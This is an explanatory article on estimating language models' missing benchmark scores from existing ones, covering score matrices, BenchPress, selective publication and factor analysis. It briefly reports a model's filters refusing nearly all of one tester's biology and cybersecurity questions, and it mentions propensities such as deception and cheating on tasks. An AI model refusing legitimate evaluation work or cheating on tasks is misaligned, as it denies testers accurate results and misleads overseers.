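# Inferring AI evaluation results that were never run

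## What it means to infer an evaluation that was never run

Inferring an AI evaluation means estimating a model's score on a test from scores that already exist, without giving the model that test. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers, universities and government institutes have written hundreds of tests for them, but the published results for most models cover only a small share. Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a statistician can often estimate a missing score reasonably well. Such estimates save time and money, but a reader who sees one in a table cannot tell it from a measured score, which is riskier when the stakes of the test are higher.

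### Benchmarks, scores and the score matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes a problem when its change to the code resolves it. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed, though a few benchmarks use a rating like chess ratings. "Evaluation" is a broader term that also covers trials in which people work with a model's help.

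A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each cell is for one model's score on one benchmark, and most cells are usually empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled a public matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the cells have a value. An inferred score is an estimate for an empty cell, calculated from the filled ones.

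Unlike shortening a test, inferring its result requires no run of that test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and with tools. It stops an agent as soon as a small classifier can predict the outcome from the agent's behaviour so far. This saves 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks, but the agent still has to start every task.

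### Why most cells are empty

Evaluations go unrun partly because they are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests models as agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running each model on each benchmark eight times, enough to see how much the results vary, would cost roughly $320,000. At the June 2026 prices listed by Shi and colleagues, one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for each of three leading models, and one pass over a related benchmark with images cost up to $2,270. Even a plain question-and-answer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, cost about $2,200 to run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

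A large developer could afford any of these sums to test its main model, and many runs cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Such costs are harder for academic groups and public institutes to afford. Developers also pay them repeatedly, because they run the same benchmarks many times during training to compare versions of a model.

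Some tests are limited more by time than by money, particularly those that involve people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Repeating such a trial for every new model release is not feasible. The participants with models could also switch freely between those of three companies, so the result does not belong in any single model's row of a score matrix.

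Outside testers have even less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they typically get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo gave no formal assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen quotes that explanation from the model's documentation and notes that under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work.

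Some evaluations are never run because testers cannot access the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that several organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic had placed filters in front of the model that refused sensitive prompts or passed them to a weaker model. The testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

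In other cases, only the test's owners can run it, because they keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Private questions or answers account for 45% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days.

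A test can also be run without producing a firm number. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, began its usual suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that testing concentrates on the most prominent and commercially influential models, and that developers report almost nothing on some subjects, such as privacy and labour. Estimates of the missing scores therefore rely on an unrepresentative sample, with the least data on obscure models and neglected subjects.

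### Three kinds of gap

The easiest gap to fill is a single missing cell. The model has scores on many other benchmarks, and many other models have scores on this one, so the cell's row and column both contain plenty of evidence.

Missing scores are harder to infer for a new model with few known scores. On release day, its row in the table may hold only a handful that the developer chose to publish. The benchmarks are familiar, but little is known about the model's strengths, and it may be stronger than any other model listed.

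When few models have taken a new test, the uncertainty is in the test's column, because nobody yet knows how hard the test is or which older tests it resembles. New columns keep appearing because old benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

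In the extreme case, no model has taken the test, and the prediction has to rely on a description of it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave language models written descriptions of experiments, with the names and results removed, and asked them to predict the scores. The best model, GPT-5, missed by an average of 14.6 points on experiments from 2025, while guessing the overall average every time would have missed by 23.0. The descriptions were therefore useful, but an error of 14.6 points can make a middling score look like a good one.

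### Three kinds of result

The cells also differ in what they measure. Most record ordinary capabilities, such as mathematics, programming or answering science questions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, for example in biology or hacking. In the eight-week laboratory trial, the organisers had the companies' safety filters switched off to find out what the models could contribute.

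A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Two models may be equally able to explain how to break into a computer network, but one refuses and the other complies. Honesty and a tendency to cheat on tasks are also propensities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators with inside information mostly test capabilities and, increasingly, propensities such as deception.

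The distinction matters because inference depends on scores moving together. Scores for ordinary capabilities should do so because a larger and better-trained model improves at most things at once. This reasoning partly applies to dangerous capabilities, since knowledge of biology is useful for both good and bad ends. It applies much less to propensities, such as whether a model refuses a request, because these depend on how the developer trained the model to behave, and two developers with equally able models can choose differently.

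### A worked example

Take three models and three tests, with one score missing.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Model C | 80 | 90 | ? |

B scores 20 points above A on every test, and C scores 20 points above B on the two tests that C has taken. A and B each score 10 points lower on Test 3 than on Test 1. So C's missing score on Test 3 should be 70, which is both 10 points below its score of 80 on Test 1 and 20 points above B's score of 50 on Test 3.

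The same arithmetic works for a new model with only one score. If model D gets 55 on Test 1, the pattern gives 65 on Test 2 and 45 on Test 3. It can't give a score for a fourth test that no model has taken, because there are no results from which to judge how hard that test is.

Correlation measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. On both Test 1 and Test 2, models A, B and C score 20 points below the average, at the average, and 20 points above it, so the correlation between the tests is exactly 1. A factor is an unobserved quantity that accounts for variation shared by many tests. Here one factor, which could be called general ability, has the values −20, 0 and 20 for A, B and C. Adding a model's value to a test's typical level (60, 70 or 50) gives the model's score on that test.

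The rank of a table is the smallest number of such ingredients that reproduce it exactly. With 70 in the empty cell, the table has rank 2, and its two ingredients are the tests' levels and the models' ability. Any other number raises the rank to 3. The determinant confirms this, because it is zero exactly when a three-by-three table has rank below 3. With *x* in the empty cell, the determinant is 14,000 − 200*x*, which is zero only when *x* is 70. Real tables never fit a low rank exactly, so matrix completion, the family of methods that fills in the empty cells of large tables, looks for a low rank that fits approximately.

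Variance explained is the share of the differences between models that the factors reproduce. It is 100% in the toy table with 70 filled in, and lower in real data. The residual is the part of a score that the factors do not reproduce.

In a held-out test, researchers check a method by hiding scores they already know, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores in their matrix, their chosen method had a median absolute error of 4.6 points, meaning that about half of its predictions were off by less than that and half by more. They add that a benchmark may still be needed even if its scores can be inferred, because running it can show where a model fails.

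In the toy table, any one of the eight known scores can be predicted exactly from the other seven, so the median absolute error on the held-out test is zero.

Now suppose somebody runs Test 3 on model C and the score is 10, so the estimate of 70 was wrong by 60 points. The other eight scores can stay the same, so the correlation between Tests 1 and 2 is still 1 and the held-out test on those scores would have come out just as well. No further calculation on the eight scores could have revealed the error. Even if the 60-point error is added to the eight held-out errors, the median is still zero because the other eight are all zero. The estimate relied on the eight scores and the assumption that no extra factor affects model C on Test 3 alone.

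That assumption is reasonable for three mathematics tests. It would be unusual for a model to score 80 and 90 on two of them and 10 on the third, and we would first suspect a fault in the test. But if Tests 1 and 2 measure programming and Test 3 measures how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, a score of 10 on Test 3 would not be surprising, because the developer may not have trained the model to refuse.

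Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored the model in two ways, first letting a weaker model answer the refused prompts and then counting each refusal as a failure. The overall score hardly moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Anyone who knew about Anthropic's filters would have expected a fall of some kind. But that knowledge came from outside the table of scores, and someone predicting a score would have no such knowledge of a hidden flaw in a model.

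Published comparisons offer some evidence that safety results vary in ways that capability scores do not reflect. In a table of ten models by Ulurmak and Kurban, capability ranges from 0.86 to 0.92 on a 0-to-1 scale, while robustness against 100 attempts to get round a model's safeguards ranges from 0.15 to 0.52. Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 both score 0.88 for capability, but 0.20 and 0.48 for robustness. The evidence is thin because the ten models were hand-picked, the scores come from tests with different procedures, and 13 of the 70 basic cells are themselves estimates, including Mistral Large 3's capability score and five of the seven entries for Grok 4. Tables about safety therefore already include estimates alongside measurements, and this one marks which are which.

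An inferred safety-test score can reveal the failure the test was designed to find only if that failure would change at least one score already in the table. If it would change none, the estimate will be the same for a safe model and an unsafe one.

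## Assembling the matrix of models and benchmarks

An inferred score depends on which scores are in the table and how people produced them. BenchPress, a prediction tool from Microsoft Research, is a useful example because Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who made it, documented each step in building its score matrix. They assembled the matrix in May 2026 and released a larger version in August.

### Collecting the scores

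Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few widely discussed models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each, they searched the developer's announcement, the system card (a longer document that usually covers safety testing), the technical report, and the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers often print rivals' scores beside their own, so these documents led to more models, whose documents Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched next. They stopped when a round of searching found no new models, and filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards.

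The resulting raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%). The downloadable version, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, has a slightly larger raw table, with 189 models and 4,903 scores. By late August the raw table had grown to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The number of scores had nearly doubled, but the number of cells had more than tripled. The share of cells with scores fell to 4.3% because new benchmarks were appearing faster than anyone could run them on existing models.

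### Choosing one value per cell

Different documents sometimes give different scores for the same model and benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the score from the announcement if there was one. Otherwise, they checked the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and the leaderboards, in that order. If two sources ranked equally, they used the more recent one. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, they kept the 100% in OpenAI's announcement and stored the 99% from the model card as an alternative.

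This order puts a developer's own announcement above any independent measurement, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that developers' figures may be too high. It is unclear how many scores this affects. The text of their paper says about half of the scores came from outside the model's own developer, but a chart caption says roughly four in five came from the developer's own materials. These could both be right if the four in five include scores that one developer published for another's model, but the paper does not explain the difference. Microsoft lists a source type and web address for every score in the dataset, but its description gives no totals that would resolve this. Either way, at least about half of the scores came from the model's own developer.

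Zeng and Papailiopoulos next removed near-duplicates by keeping one reasoning-effort setting per model, usually the one the developer featured. Many models can run at several levels of effort, and each level could have its own row. If a table had one row for a model at high effort and another for the same model at very high effort, a method could predict a hidden score in one row by copying the other. The error in a held-out test would be tiny, but it wouldn't measure how well the method predicts scores for a new model with no near-duplicate in the table.

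They aimed to keep one column per family of benchmarks for the same reason. This left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores. But the final matrix still has some closely related columns. It has two columns for the same 198 freelance programming tasks, one in percent and one in dollars earned, and three for versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Two columns for rates of false statements have a correlation of 0.997. These related columns probably make the held-out errors somewhat smaller than they would be for an entirely new kind of test.

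Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where the worst case matters most. But scores vary by chance, so the highest of ten results will tend to exceed the highest of two, which favours models that people test often.

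### Filtering out sparse rows and columns

Even without duplicates, most models had only a few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required each model to have at least 15 scores and each benchmark to have scores for at least 8 models. They had to apply the rule repeatedly, because removing a benchmark also removes its scores, which can leave some models with fewer than 15. The final matrix has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores. The August version, which uses the same thresholds, has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of its cells filled.

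The two researchers also tried other thresholds:

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum models per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 181 × 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 × 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 4.63 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |
| 20 | 16 | None left | 0 | – | – |

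A stricter filter gives a method more evidence for each remaining cell but leaves fewer models and benchmarks. At 20 and 16, each round of removals triggers another until the table is empty. The researchers measured each error only on the scores that survived that filter, so some of the improvement in the stricter rows may come from discarding the cells that were hardest to predict. They chose 15 and 8 as a practical compromise, even though several stricter filters gave lower errors.

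The filter also favours well-known developers. OpenAI has 20 models in the final matrix, Google has 12, and Anthropic and Alibaba have 11 each. Together, these four developers account for almost two thirds of the rows. Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance have one model each.

### How noisy the scores are

Running the same test twice rarely gives the same score. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which this randomness changed scores by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. Changing the harness, the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers, can move a score by more than 5 points. Scores on short tests are especially unstable because each question counts for more. On a single run of AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

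The gap between harnesses can be much larger. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, because the evaluations used different harnesses.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework and public leaderboard from Stanford University, and compared the results question by question. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, one model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but nonzero scores. They could not compare results on a third test because the order of the data had changed, so the same instructions selected different questions.

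Noise of this size limits how accurate any method can be. If a recorded score could easily have come out 3 points higher, an estimate that misses it by 3 points may be as good as a second run. Averaging over many scores reduces random noise but not consistent bias. If developers' own harnesses add 5 points to their scores, estimates based on those scores will be about 5 points too high. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore describe their estimates as extensions of the public record, which may differ from what a controlled test would find.

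### Why the gaps are not random

The usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell is equally likely to have a score. In practice, popular models get tested on popular benchmarks, and developers choose which results to announce. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks in these announcements, 63.2% were featured by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

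A gap does little harm if its cause is unrelated to the score, as when a tester runs out of money. Gaps do more harm when low scores are more likely to go unpublished. Suppose developers ran two tests on four models, published every result for Test 1, and published a result for Test 2 only if they liked it.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 2 published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 50 | 30 | No |
| Model F | 50 | 50 | Yes |
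| Model G | 70 | 50 | No |
| Model H | 70 | 70 | Yes |

Test 2 appears exactly as hard as Test 1 in the two published results, so the estimates for Test 2 are 50 for model E and 70 for model G, both 20 points too high. A new model that scores 60 on Test 1 would also get an estimate of 60 on Test 2, although the four models average 10 points lower on Test 2 than on Test 1.

A held-out test would not catch this, because a researcher can hide only scores that somebody chose to publish. If the researcher hides model F's score on Test 2 and predicts it from the rest, the prediction is 50, which is exactly right. The same method also works for model H. BenchPress has the same limit. Its errors could be larger on unpublished scores, and we can't use the matrix to measure how much larger.

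Zeng and Papailiopoulos knowingly left in the noise and uneven coverage. They wanted to predict roughly where a model would score, which is enough for someone deciding whether to run a test. Requiring a single controlled procedure would also have left too few scores to study.

### Two other collections

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built two more matrices from existing collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever. They used the same thresholds as before and kept only benchmarks scored in percent.

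| Source | Models × benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, May 2026 | 84 × 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| BenchPress, August 2026 | 129 × 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 24,879 | 7.7% |

HELM's matrix is by far the most complete, because its organisers run whole sets of tests on each model themselves. This also prevents developers from leaving out unflattering results. The organisers use the same harness for every model, which removes a major source of disagreement between scores.

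Every Eval Ever, by contrast, accepts results from anyone. In May 2026 the database of Batzner and colleagues had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 formats. That is enough to fill less than half a percent of the cells, and the filtered matrix includes only 653 of the models. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Coverage is uneven here too. GPT-4o has 4,443 results, nearly four times as many as the next model, and five companies made 23 of the 24 most tested models.

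The database also keeps conflicting results. It includes both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with whatever is known about how it was produced, and users decide which to trust. This preserves evidence that BenchPress's order of priority sets aside, but it leaves users with a lot of cleaning to do. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, as well as an entry for "Human", with 545. The service that ran the model is missing from more than 98% of the records, so restricting each model to one setting would be difficult.

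EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, classes 92% of its 134,652 scores as third-party, meaning that they come from someone other than the model's developer. But independent testers also disagree with each other. Results diverged in 475 of the 2,761 groups that EvalEval could compare across different test setups.

### How few columns concern danger or safety

Only two of the 133 benchmarks in the May BenchPress matrix directly test dangerous capabilities or safety. The dangerous-capability benchmark is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on past security flaws in real software. A model receives a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The safety benchmark is a group of tests from OLMES, an evaluation standard of the Allen Institute for AI. No benchmark in the matrix tests whether a model can help with biological or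 chemical weapons. Under a looser definition, five benchmarks on factual accuracy and one on whether a model objects to nonsensical questions could also count.

The filter removed at least three other hacking tests, according to the list Microsoft published with the data. One was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. The other two were OpenAI's own capture-the-flag sets, which contain different problems and so could not share a column. A rule that requires scores for eight models will often exclude tests that developers design for their own models.

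Safety results are also less prominent in the documents that the crawl searched first. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in release announcements dealt with safety, bias or potential harms. Developers usually put those results in system cards or model cards, which Baack and colleagues did not study. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did search those cards but still found enough for only two safety columns.

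Every Eval Ever has more safety data than BenchPress. EvalEval lists AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and 311 entries from aiXamine, a platform for safety and security testing. The two safety columns in BenchPress could hold at most 168 of its 2,604 scores, even if every model had taken both tests, so large errors in those columns would not move the median error much.

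## Testing how few dimensions explain the scores

Most methods for estimating empty cells assume that a few factors can reproduce most of the scores. Researchers have tested this assumption on language models since 2023, and studies have reported one, two, three or five factors. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and tests the studies included and how they counted the factors.

### Principal component analysis

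Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table's columns with a few weighted sums, called components. For example, four models might take two tests, each with an average score of 50.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Sum of distances from average | Test 1 minus Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Model K | 60 | 70 | 30 | −10 |
| Model L | 40 | 30 | −30 | 10 |
| Model M | 30 | 40 | −30 | −10 |

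The first step is to subtract each test's average from its scores. The second is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models. Here the two tests get equal weight, and the sum separates the strong models (J and K) from the weak ones (L and M). The third step is to find another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation. Here it is the difference between the two scores, which separates models that do better on Test 1 from those that do better on Test 2. With more tests, the third step repeats, each time with a sum uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until no variation remains.

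Squaring the values in each of the last two columns and adding them up gives each component's share of the variance. The column of sums gives 4 × 30² = 3,600 and the column of differences gives 4 × 10² = 400, so the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%. With only the first component, the estimates would be 65 on both tests for J and K, and 35 on both for L and M. Every estimate would be off by 5 points.

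Subtracting the averages also lowers the rank. The earlier table of models A, B and C goes from rank 2 to rank 1, because only the models' ability is left. When researchers describe a score matrix as rank 2, they usually mean two factors in addition to these averages.

### Factor analysis

Model J's 10-point lean towards Test 1 could reflect a real skill, luck, or a quirk in how the test words its questions. PCA does not distinguish between these, because it divides up all the variance. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence, tries to explain only the variance that tests share. With one factor, it treats each score, measured from the test's average, as

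score = loading × factor + residual

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the residual belongs to that test alone. Further factors add further terms.

If the scores are standardized and the residuals of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Statisticians therefore look for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8, so if their loadings are equal, each is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor explains 80% of each test's variance. PCA gave 90% for the same scores because its first component also included half of the variance that the tests do not share. The gap narrows with more tests. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.8, PCA gives 82% and factor analysis 80%.

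Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), describes PCA as factor analysis with every residual set to zero. If one benchmark's odd formatting lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can assign the loss to that benchmark's residual, but PCA has to include it in the components.

Factor analysis with several factors has no unique solution. An analyst can "rotate" the factors, replacing them with mixtures of each other, without changing how well they fit. One general factor and two narrower ones may therefore describe a table exactly as well as three factors of similar size that correlate with each other.

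### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor never worsens the fit to the scores already in the table, even if the factor captures only noise, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding factors.

One such rule is parallel analysis. The researcher measures the size of each component in the real table, then does the same for many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns. Even in random tables, some components are larger than others because some columns correlate by chance. The researcher keeps only the components that are larger than their random counterparts.

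Another approach is to hide some of the known scores, predict them using one factor, then two, then three, and pick the number with the lowest error. A method with too few factors misses real patterns, and one with too many does worse on the hidden scores because it fits noise in the visible ones.

The two approaches can give different answers for the same table. With a large enough sample, parallel analysis detects even small factors, but a small factor may be too hard to measure to improve any prediction.

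### Early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors, using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which suggests these are separate abilities.

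The sample of 29 models was small for this kind of analysis. OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of them, and many were different sizes or versions of the same system. One standard index of fit was 0.70, while social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues advised caution for this reason and checked the result with a second method, which grouped most of the tasks in the same way.

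Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 language models and 12 tests. They expected four factors that matched categories of human ability, but the four-factor model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, although they noted that this method gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. A one-factor model fitted poorly, so they chose a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

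Later papers give different figures for how much of the variance in scores the general factor explained. Zeng and Papailiopoulos quote 85%, and Kearns quotes 65.6%. The original paper calculates 65.6% by adding the squares of the 12 loadings to get 7.87 and dividing by 12. In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores.

Part of the difference from people may come from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 were sets of questions from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. They also left out next-word prediction, which made up one of the three factors in the 2023 study. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from rotation, because Burnell and colleagues spread the variance over three correlated factors and did not try to extract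 a general one.

The general factor also appears in more recent data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis again pointed to one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

### Evidence for two factors in BenchPress

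Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a held-out test on their May 2026 matrix at several ranks. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks.

They ran this test on the raw scores and again on their logits, and rank 2 was best both times. The logit of a percentage score *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(100 − *s*), which is 0 for a score of 50, about 2.2 for 90 and about 4.6 for 99. Taking logits stretches out the top and bottom of the scale, where a few points can represent a large difference in ability.

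To rule out copying from closely related models, the two researchers removed the newest 17 models from the table all at once. They predicted each one separately, using the older models and two thirds of its own known scores. Two factors still gave the lowest error on the logit scale, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on the raw scores. This harder test therefore supports using few factors, but the case for a second one depends on the scale.

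The researchers' other evidence comes from smaller tables with no empty cells, cut from the full matrix. PCA on these requires no estimated scores.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Most components possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

Two components explain more than 90% of the variance in every case, but most of that comes from the first. The second adds between 6 and 13 percentage points.

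The totals are less impressive than they look, for the reasons in the last column. Once the averages are subtracted, a table of six models has at most five components, so the largest two would explain at least 40% of the variance even in random data. The only table with many models has just four benchmarks. None of these results shows that two factors would explain 90% of a complete table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Factors that explain a high share overall can also barely explain a single column of scores.

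### Correlations from five models

Small samples cause a similar problem for correlations between pairs of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared every pair that had at least five models in common and found each benchmark's closest match. The median correlation with the closest match was 0.97, and for 127 of 132 benchmarks it was at least 0.85, ignoring sign.

Some of these matches make little sense. GDPval, which tests professional work tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, but this is based on only five models, all among the most advanced. The researchers warn that the strongest model overall tends to lead on both tests, so nearly any two benchmarks would correlate in such a sample. The closest match for HealthBench, a medical test, is a long-document test with a correlation of −0.79. Taken literally, this would mean that models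 that are better at following long documents are worse at medicine.

Chance alone can produce high correlations in a sample this small. If two tests are unrelated and their scores follow a bell curve, five models will give a correlation above 0.85 or below -0.85 about 7% of the time. When a test is compared with 20 unrelated ones, the best match will be at least that strong about three times in four.

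These correlations therefore overstate how well one test can stand in for another. Even with this generous way of choosing matches, the OLMES safety tests had a weaker match than any other benchmark, a correlation of 0.62 with a programming test. Predicting held-out scores gives stronger evidence, because a match that arose by chance will usually fail to predict them.

### What the second factor measures

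In BenchPress, the first factor ranks models by strength. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 near the top and Llama 3.2 1B at the bottom. Zeng and Papailiopoulos read the second factor as a lean towards certain domains, with programming and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

A weakness of this reading is that the researchers calculated the two factors from a completed matrix, in which more than three quarters of the scores were estimates that already assumed two factors. They checked the first factor against the real scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. They describe no such check for the second factor. The five models at its programming end all came out before the 2026 mathematics competitions at its other end, so part of the contrast may come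 from estimated scores.

The second factor could also reflect a developer's priorities. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham estimated the missing scores behind the index from similar cases, then applied PCA. The first component explained about half of the variance. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis, which compares components with those that random data would produce.

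Burnham's second component had tests of using a computer and doing office work at one end, and tests of vision and very hard mathematics at the other. A colleague of Burnham's recognised the pattern from the models involved. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Burnham thinks this matches Anthropic's focus on models that write code and carry out tasks.

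BenchPress partly matches Burnham's analysis. Four of the five models at the programming end of its second factor are versions of Claude, and both analyses place advanced mathematics at the opposite end from Claude. They differ on agent tests, where Burnham found Claude models on the same side as computer use, while BenchPress puts them opposite web research.

For a third explanation, Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), in which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt relate the second factor to how much a model has been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. As the title indicates, rankings agree better when every model is trained for a test before taking it.

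These explanations are compatible. A developer that cares about programming will train its models on programming tasks, which makes them relatively strong in that domain and similar to one another. But the explanations have different consequences for inference. The factor may shift when a developer changes its plans if it reflects the developer's priorities. If it reflects preparation, a little extra training could raise one score and make an estimate based on the other scores too low.

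### Whether the general factor is only model size

Children's height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Kearns argues that language models' test scores correlate for a similar reason. Larger models score higher on most tests, so what looks like a general ability may mostly reflect model size.

Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems. Parallel analysis indicated five factors, probably in part because such a large sample makes small factors detectable. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all five explained. Model size, measured by the logarithm of the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

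In the structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposes as an alternative, size influences each capability to a different degree, and the capabilities influence the scores, with a residual for each task. The model also replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, so scores level off at 100% for the strongest models and at the guessing rate for the weakest, which is 50% on a question with two options.

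In this model the largest factor falls from 72% to 41%, and the next two account for 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But the thesis also includes a version that has the S-shaped curves but leaves out size, and its three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves alone were enough to break up the dominant factor.

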